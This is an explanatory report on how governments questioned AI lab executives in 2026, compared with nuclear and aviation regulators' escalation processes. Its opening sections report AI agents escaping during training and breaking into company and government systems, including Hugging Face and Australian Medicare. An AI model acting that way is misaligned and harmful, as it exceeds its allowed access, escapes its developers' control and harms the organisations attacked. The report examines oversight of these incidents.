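- It will review its agents' tests back to November 2025 to look for other breaches.
- It will monitor new models more closely during training. Kwon said that real-time monitoring was already running, with an alarm if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't meant to.
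- It will "adjust our approach" if it finds more Australian incidents.
- It will set up a taskforce in Australia on managing the risks of more capable AI.
- It will support a legal duty to disclose incidents.

The review of old tests is the most definite of these, because it has a starting date. OpenAI had said the week before that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day checking about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour, using around 7,000 specialised chips. Kwon also said work on alignment, which aims to make models do what their developers intend, now used a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power. He said the share had "substantially increased" but seems not to have given the earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

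There is some evidence on the promise of faster warnings. The week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is Kwon's own account of one case. The warning came before he testified, so the prime minister's public rebuke is a more likely cause than the hearing. There is little public evidence so far on the taskforce or the log review's results.

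Orr said Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He said the company would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it did find any. He too would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. The government is also reviewing the Medicare breach and whether it broke Australian law.

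### The UK's committee hearing

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already examining the government's economic strategy for AI when, in September, it invited four companies to a session on AI security. It did not call the hearing over a single incident. UK Parliament listed possible questions, including whether the law should require safety testing before release and whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

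On 13 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each sent their head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Google DeepMind and Meta also sent executives. OpenAI's witness, Tom Duff Gordon, cited his company's decision to scrap the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as evidence that it takes safety seriously. "We found it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment," he told MPs, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

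It is fair evidence, since the company gave up a product it could have sold. But MPs would need to know more to judge it, such as how close the model came to release, who stopped it and whether anyone argued for going ahead. A regional head of policy may not have been present when the decision was made.

Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, said, "For our deployed models, we think they are safe". He limited this claim to deployed models, but the break-ins that alarmed governments happened during training and testing. Neither company appears to have promised the committee anything specific.

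On 28 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Altman within days, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were about the pace of progress. He also asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Downing Street announced no commitments from the companies.

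### Letters and a subpoena in the United States

Senator Hawley's letter of 9 September did not itself compel a reply, but it was sharper than anything the Commons committee sent. He accused OpenAI of redacting important details from what it published about the Hugging Face break-in, and called it "reckless" to keep testing after detecting rogue behaviour. He wanted internal records as well as answers, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

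OpenAI responded in public by calling for mandatory national regulation of AI, which didn't answer Hawley's questions about what staff knew in July. His deadline passed on 1 October, and neither he nor OpenAI seems to have published any answers since.

California's attorney general had stronger powers. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, after the company disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. He wanted information about these and other incidents. A spokesman said OpenAI looked forward to providing it, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The subpoena was addressed to the company, so no executive had to answer questions in person.

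Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reported. He is relying partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, such an order would matter far more than the penalties unless the court counted very many violations.

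OpenAI's spokesman said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported that, on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI also announced that outside researchers would independently evaluate its models' safety, including teams from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The filing is unlikely to have caused this arrangement, which probably took longer than a day to negotiate, but the months of investigation beforehand might have.

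President Trump has described a much harsher method. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that his administration had learnt that the head of a big AI company was "doing something bad with AI". He said officials told the executive to kiss his wife good night because he would be going to jail in the morning, and "this person totally changed everything", according to Business Standard's *Trump says he threatened AI executive with arrest over security concerns*.

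This claim is unverified. Trump did not name the executive or the company, or say what the offence was or what changed. No other witness appears to have confirmed it. If true, it would be the clearest case in 2026 of pressure on an individual changing a lab's behaviour, but there is too little detail to check whether the change had anything to do with safety.

### Politicians called, and policy staff often came

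Most of those who called executives in were politicians, and most of the rest were law enforcers such as Bonta and the Federal Trade Commission. The European Commission's AI Office is closer to a safety regulator, and it had sent written questions.

Politicians can get a quick response because companies fear new laws and bad headlines, but following up is harder. A committee moves on to its next inquiry, and a minister has no inspectors to send into a lab six months later to check whether the alarms work. In Canada, Solomon had to ask a research institute to look at OpenAI's protocols.

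The companies often sent people whose job is to deal with governments. O'Leary wrote OpenAI's letter to Canada, and regional policy heads represented OpenAI and Anthropic in London. They can explain their company's position well, but they don't run model training and probably can't stop it. The Australian committee did better with Kwon, who answers for OpenAI's strategy, and Orr, who runs safeguards at Anthropic.

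Altman did talk to politicians, usually in private. He met US lawmakers in late July to discuss the security breach and future models, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026), and he held the call with Solomon in March. A private conversation may be franker than a televised one, but it leaves no record that the next minister or committee can hold him to.

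Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI labs use, had a harder time in December. He spent a long closed session with leaders of two House committees on 1 December and testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Both sessions were about chip smuggling to China, not the safety of AI models, but the method of questioning is relevant here. Between them, the House committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on his own.

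Lawmakers said Teter contradicted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Teter told them that Alice Huang, a customer's executive with suspected links to Chinese intelligence, had asked Jensen Huang for a job at Nvidia. One congressman complained that Jensen Huang hadn't mentioned this the day before, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Another said Jensen Huang's most frequent answers had been "I do not recall" and "I don't know".

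A committee learns very little from a chief executive who gives answers like those, but the House committees still learnt something by questioning a second person separately. They could do the same with an AI lab by asking its head of security what he or she told the chief executive in May, and then asking the chief executive. No committee is known to have tried this with an AI lab in 2026.

Huang told senators that Nvidia was strengthening its preparedness and that its supply chain was so complex that no company alone could stop smuggling, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. So even questioning the chief executive at a hostile public hearing produced a fairly vague promise.

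### Did the calls cause the pauses?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed some of their work. A letter or hearing can only have caused a pause if the lab knew it was coming when it decided to pause. Comparing the timing of these events therefore rules out some of the possible links between them.

| Date | What governments did | What the labs did |
|---|---|---|
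| Late July | US lawmakers met Altman privately | |
| 18 August | | OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 31 August | | Anthropic said it was pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| 5 September | | OpenAI promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents |
| 9 September | Hawley wrote to Altman | |
| 16 September | | OpenAI reported six more incidents and promised regular reports |
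| 22 September | A UK committee published its invitations | |
| 24–25 September | Albanese revealed the Medicare breach | OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models |
| 27–28 September | An Australian senator announced requests to Altman and Amodei | The press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September | California subpoenaed OpenAI | |
| 6 October | Kwon testified in Sydney | |
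| 13 October | Policy heads testified in London | |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | OpenAI announced outside evaluations |
| 28–30 November | Burnham spoke to Amodei | Anthropic said it had delayed training a new model |

Hawley's letter can't have caused OpenAI's August pause, which came three weeks earlier. The pause, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, covered reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) on models OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its safeguards in response, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August.

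Political pressure may still have played some part in the August pause. Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in the last week of July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). Nobody has said publicly that Warner or anyone else asked for a pause. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and OpenAI needed time to work out how.

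The September pause is harder to explain. By the 25th, OpenAI had said that it would stop most remaining training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. That was 16 days after Hawley's letter, a day after Albanese's announcement and five days after an agent had escaped during training. OpenAI's incident report attributes the pause to the escape, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. The timing fits both explanations, and it also fits political pressure. OpenAI's account is at least specific, and a new escape would give a lab good reason to stop even without a senator's letter.

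OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the hearings in Sydney and London. Duff Gordon told MPs that the model had failed on safety grounds in the company's own tests. OpenAI already knew when it shelved the model that British MPs wanted to see the company, so a wish to avoid awkward questions could have made the decision easier. But no authority is known to have asked OpenAI to hold the model back.

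Anthropic's delay in November came two days after Amodei's conversation with Burnham. Amodei said the company was postponing the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safety guardrails. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and said the delay could get longer if safety progress disappointed him, The Business Times reported. It seems unlikely that one phone call led Anthropic to rearrange its main project over a weekend, and Downing Street hasn't claimed that it did.

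There is a stronger case that the calls changed how companies talk to governments. OpenAI set up police contacts in Canada because ministers asked. In Australia, it first sent a single email, weeks late, to a public inbox. After the prime minister complained, it gave a warning within 48 hours. But the government can't take all the credit. OpenAI had promised a reporting framework on 5 September, after it emerged that an unreported breakout in the spring had led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). It had also begun regular incident reports by the middle of that month, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Still, it sent the Australian government that email five days after promising the framework, so the public complaint probably explains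 why it warned the next government faster and more directly.

A lab that expects trouble from governments may pause before any of them writes to it, so a timeline can't show whether the prospect of government action led to the pause. The lab's executives would then have good reason to describe the decision as their own. Board minutes and internal messages from August and September might show what they were worried about at the time, and California could obtain some of those through its lawsuit.

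## How do nuclear regulators escalate from a plant to its chief executive?

The politicians who called in AI executives in 2026 had to decide each time whom to invite and what to do if the answers were poor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, decides most of this in advance. Its Action Matrix is a public table that sets out, for each level of safety performance, who will meet the company and how closely inspectors will examine the plant, and it requires plants at the lowest level to shut down.

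### The Action Matrix, column by column

The NRC gives each problem at a plant a colour. Green means very low importance for safety or security, White low, Yellow moderate and Red high. Some colours come from inspectors' findings and others from performance indicators that the company reports every quarter, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. Anything worse than Green normally counts against the plant until it passes a follow-up inspection. The table below follows the current edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), issued on 14 May.

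| Column | What puts a plant there | Who meets the company | Extra inspection | How the plant gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Nothing worse than Green, except White findings that the company identified itself | Nobody, beyond routine contact | None | Not applicable |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or more White problems | A branch chief or division director | A check on the company's analysis of the cause | Pass the inspection |
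| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow problem | The head of the NRC's regional office, who meets senior management | A broader check, including the NRC's own look at how far the problem extends | Pass the inspection |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellow problems, or one Red | The NRC's executive director for operations, its top staff official, and separately the commissioners | A review of weaknesses across the plant | Pass the inspection and complete an agreed list of actions |
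| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will run the plant safely | The executive director and the commissioners | Inspections against a restart checklist | Satisfy the NRC before restarting |

From Column 2 onwards, the company must work out why the problem arose, and inspectors check its analysis. NRC officials usually meet the company to discuss its fixes after the inspection, so they have their own evidence. The meeting may be only a conference call in Column 2, but it is normally public in Column 3. A company that stays in Column 3 for three years may have to explain itself to the five commissioners who head the agency.

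In Column 4, senior managers should meet the commissioners within about six months to present their plans. The NRC also expects the company to hire outsiders to assess its safety culture. The NRC then records the company's commitments, including spoken ones, in a confirmatory action letter. The plant can leave Column 4 once inspectors have checked the actions that the letter identifies for this purpose. Altman's video call with Canada's AI minister does not seem to have been followed by a similar letter.

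The plant stays in Column 4 until it has met the terms of the letter, even if inspectors have closed all the original findings. The NRC checks whether new events reveal the same weaknesses, and it expects real improvement to take longer than several quarters. For up to two years after the plant leaves Column 4, senior officials may keep attending meetings and inspectors may spend up to 200 extra hours at the plant.

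NRC officials have limited discretion to be lenient, because the executive director must approve any departure from the matrix and tell the commissioners. A company also can't avoid escalation by fixing one problem just before the next is confirmed. If a Yellow finding closes in February and inspectors identify another problem in March that is later rated Yellow, both count for that quarter and the plant moves to Column 4.

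Column 5 is for plants that the NRC no longer trusts, and the NRC orders them to shut down. One example it gives of grounds for this is a pattern of management failing to stop significant problems from recurring. The NRC does not appear to have put any plant in this column since the system began in 2000, though it has used a separate process for plants that were already shut down with serious problems.

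The matrix specifies the rank of the NRC's representative at each stage, but for the company it specifies only "senior licensee management" (the licensee is the company that holds the licence). The chief executive could therefore send the head of the nuclear division, though a company would find it awkward to send anyone junior when the commissioners are meeting it in public.

A second route can go above the chief executive to the company's board of directors. The NRC also tracks whether many small findings point to one broad weakness, such as staff not following procedures or the company not fixing known problems. If the weakness persists through several assessment letters and the usual follow-up hasn't worked, the head of the regional office or the director of reactor regulation may meet the board.

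### One plant's five years

Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant run by the utility Entergy, went from Column 3 to Column 4 and back to Column 1. On 31 March 2013, a temporary lifting frame collapsed while contractors were moving a generator part weighing more than 500 tons. The accident killed one worker, injured eight and disrupted both reactors. In June 2014 the NRC issued a Yellow finding for each reactor, which moved them to Column 3.

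Inspectors had meanwhile found gaps in the plant's flood protection, which led to another Yellow finding in January 2015. Both reactors now had two Yellow findings, so the NRC moved them to Column 4 that March.

The full inspection took place in early 2016. Inspectors traced part of the plant's decline to staff cuts that had begun in 2007. Managers had failed to deal with the effect of those cuts on workload. In June 2016 the NRC set out Entergy's commitments in a confirmatory action letter. Its inspectors spent the next two years checking whether Entergy was meeting them, and in June 2018 the plant returned to Column 1.

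This case is good evidence that the NRC follows through, since it kept checking for two years after Entergy made its promises. It is weaker evidence that the matrix works quickly, because the recovery ended more than five years after the accident. Entergy's chief executive kept his job throughout, and the NRC let the plant operate for most of that time.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The same findings would still put Arkansas Nuclear One in Column 4, but smaller failures now draw a weaker response from the regulator. Until this year, three White problems in the same area of performance moved a plant to Column 3. Under the May edition, a plant with any number of White problems stays in Column 2, where the company meets a branch chief or division director. White findings that the company identifies itself no longer count towards the plant's column, though inspectors still check that the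 company has fixed them.

These changes began with a 2024 law and a May 2025 presidential order, which directed the NRC to cut unnecessary burdens. Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, argued that companies would look harder for problems if finding them carried no penalty. She also noted that since 2015 no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating White problems, so the old rule seemed to make little difference.

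The threat of escalation may still have had an effect. A company that knows a third White problem will bring in the head of the regional office has a reason to avoid one, and if the threat works, no plant reaches Column 3. Gavrilas, then the NRC's executive director, conceded that plants with persistent problems might stay in Column 2 "longer than appropriate". She suggested that the NRC could depart from the matrix in such cases, but that would bring back the discretion that fixed thresholds were meant to limit.

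One commissioner, Matthew Marzano, thought the change to the threshold was premature. He argued in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* that companies would already have fewer White problems on their record once problems they found themselves stopped counting, and that three of the remaining kind might then be good evidence of real decline. The Commission still approved both changes on 26 January 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

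The wording has softened too. In June 2025, Gavrilas described a Yellow finding as having "substantial" significance, but the May edition uses "moderate". Column 4 still has "repetitive" in its name, but its entry criteria are now based only on the number and colour of the problems.

The NRC is also moving to inspect less. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed changes that, with others already approved, would cut direct inspection by 38%, from about 2,012 hours a year to roughly 1,250 at a typical site with two reactors. Every plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, who are based there permanently.

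There is a reasonable case for the cut. King reports that events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years, and that unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s. Findings worse than Green were also about 70% less common after 2015 than before, but this is weaker evidence because some of the drop came from changes in how the NRC grades security problems.

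For repeat failures, the most important cut is to the team inspection that checks whether a company finds and fixes its own problems. In 2023, the Commission refused to reduce the frequency of this inspection from every two years to every three. In March 2026, it approved the change and also cut the team by two people, according to Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*. The Commission told staff to assess the combined effect of all the changes later and allowed them to restore inspections if safety declines significantly.

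Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will also stop leading the security drills in which a mock force attacks the plant. The company will run the drills while NRC inspectors observe, which will give the company more control over the test.

### The watch list and the trouble with promises

The NRC adopted the matrix because its earlier system depended too much on judgement. From 1986, the agency's senior managers met twice a year to discuss plants in decline. The NRC put the worst on a watch list, which brought more inspections and bad publicity, and told the management of other plants that their plants had been discussed.

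*Nuclear Regulation* (1997) is a critical review of this system by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress. Over 11 years the NRC had put 41 plants on the list, 37% of the country's total, but had never precisely defined the criteria for adding or removing one. NRC managers discussed Salem, in New Jersey, and Millstone, in Connecticut, for three or four years before listing them. By the time Salem went on the list, its owner had shut it down over safety problems. The NRC never listed Cooper, in Nebraska, despite a long shutdown in 1994 and 1995. Consultants found ten other unlisted plants whose safety indicators were much like those of listed plants.

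The NRC delayed partly because it was willing to believe executives. Salem's managers met the agency many times, promised improvements, produced action plans and changed the senior team more than once, but the same problems continued for years. At Millstone, the NRC's inspector general found that new initiatives and reorganisations had "lulled the NRC staff" into giving the company too much time. The NRC let Cooper restart based on promises from the plant's managers and the agency's own monitoring of progress. The plant improved for several months and then declined again, and an audit found that it had not fixed many of the problems.

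The three plants GAO studied are the best American evidence on what meetings alone achieve. The executives attended, and some seem to have meant what they said, but the NRC had no early and reliable way to tell whether anything had changed. GAO chose these plants because they had gone badly, so they can't show how often a meeting and a promise were enough elsewhere.

Bad news also did not always reach the NRC officials who could act on it. In 1993, workers at Millstone tried about 30 times over 74 days to seal a leak in a high-pressure steam line without shutting down the reactor, and eventually made it worse. The NRC's senior inspector at the site had recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled him. The agency's former executive director told GAO he would have ordered a shutdown immediately if he had known.

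The NRC later fined Millstone $237,500. GAO estimated that an idle plant cost between $249,000 and $310,000 a day, so the fine was less than the cost of a one-day shutdown. Salem paid more in fines than any other plant in the 1996 financial year, but its $600,000 total equaled the cost of only about two idle days. GAO concluded that keeping a plant shut until the company had dealt with its problems was effective, but the NRC often took this step years late.

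The new system most directly addresses the complaints about unclear criteria and delay, because a Yellow finding moves a plant into closer oversight without anyone having to agree that its managers are failing. It deals less directly with GAO's complaint that the NRC didn't judge managers' competence, since a weak executive team will still attract attention mainly through problems at the plant.

### Peach Bottom: a shutdown and a letter to the board

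By 1997 the NRC had only once ordered an operating plant to shut down, according to GAO. That was Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, on 31 March 1987. The NRC had learnt that control room operators were sleeping on duty, and that supervisors knew and did nothing. The order barred the owner, Philadelphia Electric, from restarting the plant until the NRC was satisfied.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had already been pressing Philadelphia Electric to improve for several years, as the political scientist Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The industry set up INPO after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it inspects its members' plants and reports privately to their executives. INPO can't close a plant, and the company's leaders had done too little about its criticisms.

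After the shutdown, Philadelphia Electric presented a recovery plan that focused on the plant and its operators. The NRC found the plan inadequate because it did not properly address management at headquarters. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a scathing letter to the company's chairman and chief executive, Lee Everett. He argued that the company's approach to running nuclear plants hadn't fundamentally changed and was unlikely to. INPO made sure the board of directors saw the criticism as well.

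Everett and the company's president, John Austin, both left their posts within months. Joseph Paquette became chief executive that spring. In August the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and more than thirty individual operators much smaller amounts. It let the first reactor restart in April 1989, two years after the order.

INPO had given the company similar messages before and after the shutdown, but only the later ones led to a change in senior leadership. The most obvious difference is that the plant was now earning nothing and couldn't until the company convinced the NRC that its management had changed, which gave the board a strong financial reason to listen to Pate.

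But the order didn't require anyone to resign, and we can't separate its effect from the scandal's. Operators sleeping in a control room made national news, and the company also faced anger over the cost of buying electricity elsewhere. INPO's letter probably mattered too, because the chairman couldn't easily dismiss it as the work of a regulator that didn't understand the business. INPO's other member utilities knew that one badly run plant could bring stricter rules for all of them.

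### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa: the same president, questioned twice

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) questioned a company's leaders before letting it restart a plant. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant when three of its reactors melted down in 2011, wanted to restart two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. In July 2017 the NRA's commissioners called in TEPCO's new chairman, Takashi Kawamura, and its new president, Tomoaki Kobayakawa. The NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, criticised them for showing too little initiative in the Fukushima clean-up.

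TEPCO replied in writing in August, and Kobayakawa returned for more questions. The NRA then accepted that the company was fit to run reactors, provided its promises became binding. TEPCO wrote seven of them into the plant's operational safety programme, a set of rules that the NRA approves and can enforce. They included finishing the clean-up at Fukushima and not putting profit before safety. The programme also made the president responsible for nuclear safety. The NRA approved it in October 2020.

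By then, the plant's security was failing. On 20 September 2020, an employee had used a colleague's ID card to get into the central control room. Intruder detection equipment had also been breaking down at more than a dozen places since March, and plant staff had not set up adequate substitutes. TEPCO told the NRA's staff about the ID card the next day, but the NRA's staff didn't tell the commissioners until January 2021. The commissioners therefore didn't know about it when they approved the seven promises.

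The binding rules can't fairly be blamed for these failures, because both problems began before the rules took effect. The 2017 questioning is more open to criticism. The NRA had a lot of power over TEPCO then, since the company couldn't restart the plant without its permission. But the commissioners used that power mainly to get assurances about general attitudes to safety, which did little to help the plant's security staff.

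In March 2021 the NRA graded the detector failures Red. The year before, it had introduced an inspection system modelled on the American one, with the same four colours and five similar categories. In April it banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant until the plant returned to the first category. The order also prevented a restart, because TEPCO couldn't load fuel into a reactor. That September the company replaced the heads of the plant and of its nuclear division, while Kobayakawa took a pay cut and stayed on.

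Before it would lift the ban, the NRA required TEPCO to protect the plant properly, show that it could find and correct its own weaknesses, and have a system to stop the improvements from fading. Inspectors broke these three conditions down into 27 points to check. In May 2023 they were satisfied on 23, but the NRA kept the ban in place because four remained.

By December 2023 the inspectors were satisfied. The NRA's chairman visited the plant, and the commissioners questioned Kobayakawa again before lifting the ban on the 27th. They could compare his answers with more than two years of inspection results, which they couldn't do in 2017. TEPCO still needed the local government's consent, and it restarted one reactor in January 2026.

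## What happened when aviation and offshore oil regulators took repeated failures to top management?

Japan's nuclear regulator learnt more from questioning TEPCO's president after two years of inspections than it had from his promises in 2017. Aviation and offshore oil regulators have also taken repeated failures to top managers. In the United States, Boeing's leaders made promises while the government limited how many planes the company could build. In Norway, managers at the oil company Equinor made promises for more than a decade without a similar limit on the company's output.

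### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an emergency exit that some airlines don't need. Nobody died, partly because the seats next to the hole were empty.

The plane's fuselage had arrived at Boeing's factory with five badly fitted rivets, and workers opened the door plug to reach them. Nobody properly documented the job or put back the four bolts that held the plug in place, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing’s New Traveled Work Process Is Key To Its Rate Ramp-Up Plans*. Later inspections did not catch the missing bolts.

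In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents but can't punish anyone, blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give workers enough training, guidance and supervision to follow the procedure for removing parts. Staff had struggled with that procedure for about ten years, and Boeing's attempts to fix it hadn't worked, so the accident was close to a repeat failure in the strict sense. The board also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and inspects the factories that build them, because its audits had not made Boeing deal with recurring breaches.

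The factory had meanwhile lost many of its experienced workers. One executive told the NTSB that the share of employees with ten or more years at Boeing had fallen from 50% to about 25% in a decade, according to the Oman Observer's *Boeing tackles quality with a ‘war on defects’*.

A separate expert panel reported to the FAA on 26 February 2024. Congress had asked for the panel after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the panel had begun work before the door plug came off. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. It also found that some employees doubted they could raise problems without retaliation, and it made 53 recommendations.

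### A plan in 90 days

The next day, FAA administrator Michael Whitaker met Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun. The FAA then gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to fix what it called "systemic" quality-control problems (Johnsson, 2024, *Boeing slapped with 90-day ultimatum for plan to fix ‘systemic’ quality-control issues*).

Investors were relieved. One analyst said the FAA could have imposed its own plan, and Boeing's shares rose by as much as 3.2%, according to HeraldNet's *FAA gives Boeing 90 days to develop plan*. Letting a company write its own plan makes sense because its managers know the factory better than the regulator does, but they may choose measures that are easy to carry out. The FAA reduced that risk by requiring the plan to address the expert panel's recommendations and the results of the FAA's own audit. It also checked Boeing's progress after 30 and 60 days.

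The audit lasted six weeks, according to OPB's *Boeing promises big changes as the plane maker looks to rebuild trust* (2024). Inspectors found breaches in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing process, handled parts and stored them. The New York Times reported that Boeing had failed 33 of the 89 product checks. The FAA therefore had its own evidence about the factory before Calhoun presented the plan.

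He did so on 30 May, in a three-hour meeting at the FAA's headquarters. According to the FAA (2024), Boeing promised simpler work instructions, more training, closer oversight of suppliers, more internal audits and a stronger system for employees to report safety concerns. Fortune (2024) reported that Boeing also accepted all of the expert panel's recommendations.

After that meeting, senior FAA officials planned to meet Boeing every week to go through the company's figures and every month for a fuller review. Whitaker planned to see the chief executive every quarter. By then Calhoun had announced that he would leave, as part of a wider change of management. The FAA had not publicly asked him to go. The heads of several large airlines had asked to meet Boeing's board without him, so unhappy customers may have played a larger part in his departure than the FAA did. His successor, Kelly Ortberg,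 met Whitaker within weeks of starting in August.

### Six indicators and a cap on production

The FAA had already taken its most important step on 24 January, when it told Boeing that it would not allow any expansion of 737 MAX production (FAA, 2024). That capped output at 38 planes a month. Reuters called the decision an "unprecedented intervention in production schedules" in *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers* (Insinna, Shepardson and Barrington, 2024). Boeing had been planning to build about 50 a month within a couple of years, and airlines and suppliers had made their plans around that.

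On the day Boeing presented its plan, Whitaker, in *Press Conference on Boeing’s Roadmap for Continuous Improvement*, said the FAA would approve no increase until it was satisfied. To help it decide, Boeing and the FAA settled on six performance indicators, which Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* defines roughly as follows:

- the share of employees who are proficient in core skills
- hours spent redoing faulty work from suppliers and from Boeing's own parts factories
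- parts shortages per day
- hours of rework per plane in final assembly
- unfinished jobs that remain when a plane leaves the factory
- defects that earlier checks missed, per plane, before delivery

Whitaker (2024), in *Implementation of Boeing's Comprehensive Action Plan*, told Congress that September that each indicator has limits that trigger corrective action. If unfinished jobs rise above the limit, for example, Boeing has to respond, and it has a weaker case for building more planes. That indicator is directly relevant to the accident because staff are most likely to lose track of jobs done out of sequence.

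The indicators measure the factory's work much better than its culture. Rework could fall because workers are making fewer mistakes or because they are reporting fewer. The FAA partly guarded against underreporting by putting more inspectors in the factories and having them talk to employees directly. It also issued the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX itself, as it had since the crashes. After the door-plug accident, FAA inspectors examined the planes for certification instead of relying on audits, according to IndustryWeek.

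This was a change for the FAA as well as for Boeing. Whitaker told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off before the accident and had focused too much on auditing paperwork.

### How Boeing got the cap raised

For more than a year the cap had little direct effect, because Boeing couldn't build 38 planes a month. It slowed its assembly lines in early 2024 to deal with defects, and a strike that autumn stopped them for about seven weeks. Production reached 38 a month around May 2025.

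The FAA raised the cap to 42 on 17 October 2025, after inspectors carried out "extensive reviews" of the production lines, according to Yamat and Funk (2025). In late May 2026 Boeing announced that it could move to 47. It had tested its production system at that rate and then completed what it called a "capstone review" with the FAA, according to AviationPros. The FAA again cited extensive reviews by its inspectors.

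That evidence is difficult for outsiders to judge because neither Boeing nor the FAA appears to have published the thresholds for the six indicators or a full set of results. Hamilton, who runs the aviation site Leeham News, has complained that Boeing announced progress on quality and safety while releasing little data to support it.

In January 2025 Boeing said it had dealt with more than 70% of the action items from employee feedback sessions, according to the Columbia Basin Herald's *Boeing International updates safety and quality plan*. This figure measures Boeing's activity, not whether its planes had fewer defects. Ortberg's statement in October 2026 that rework in final assembly had improved by 40% since the start of 2025 is more useful because it describes a result, but it is still one figure that the company picked. Boeing also says it now includes safety and quality measures when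 it assesses executives' performance, but it doesn't make clear how much of their pay depends on them.

By late 2026 the FAA was no longer limiting Boeing's 737 production. Ortberg said in September that output was "not stable yet" at 47 a month, according to CAPA's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9* (2026). The main cause was slow wing production, as Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported. In October, Boeing postponed stable production at 47 until 2027 and the next increase, to 52, until the second half of that year. It also said it would miss its 2026 target of 500 deliveries of 737s, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

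These delays could mean that Boeing is running the factory poorly, or that managers have stopped pushing planes through before the work is ready. Ortberg gave some support to the second explanation in May, when he said that Boeing's main 737 factory couldn't reach 57 planes a month "with our current safety and quality processes" and that Boeing had therefore added an assembly line elsewhere. Managers who treated safety as an obstacle might have tried to change those processes instead.

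### Five Norwegian incidents with similar causes

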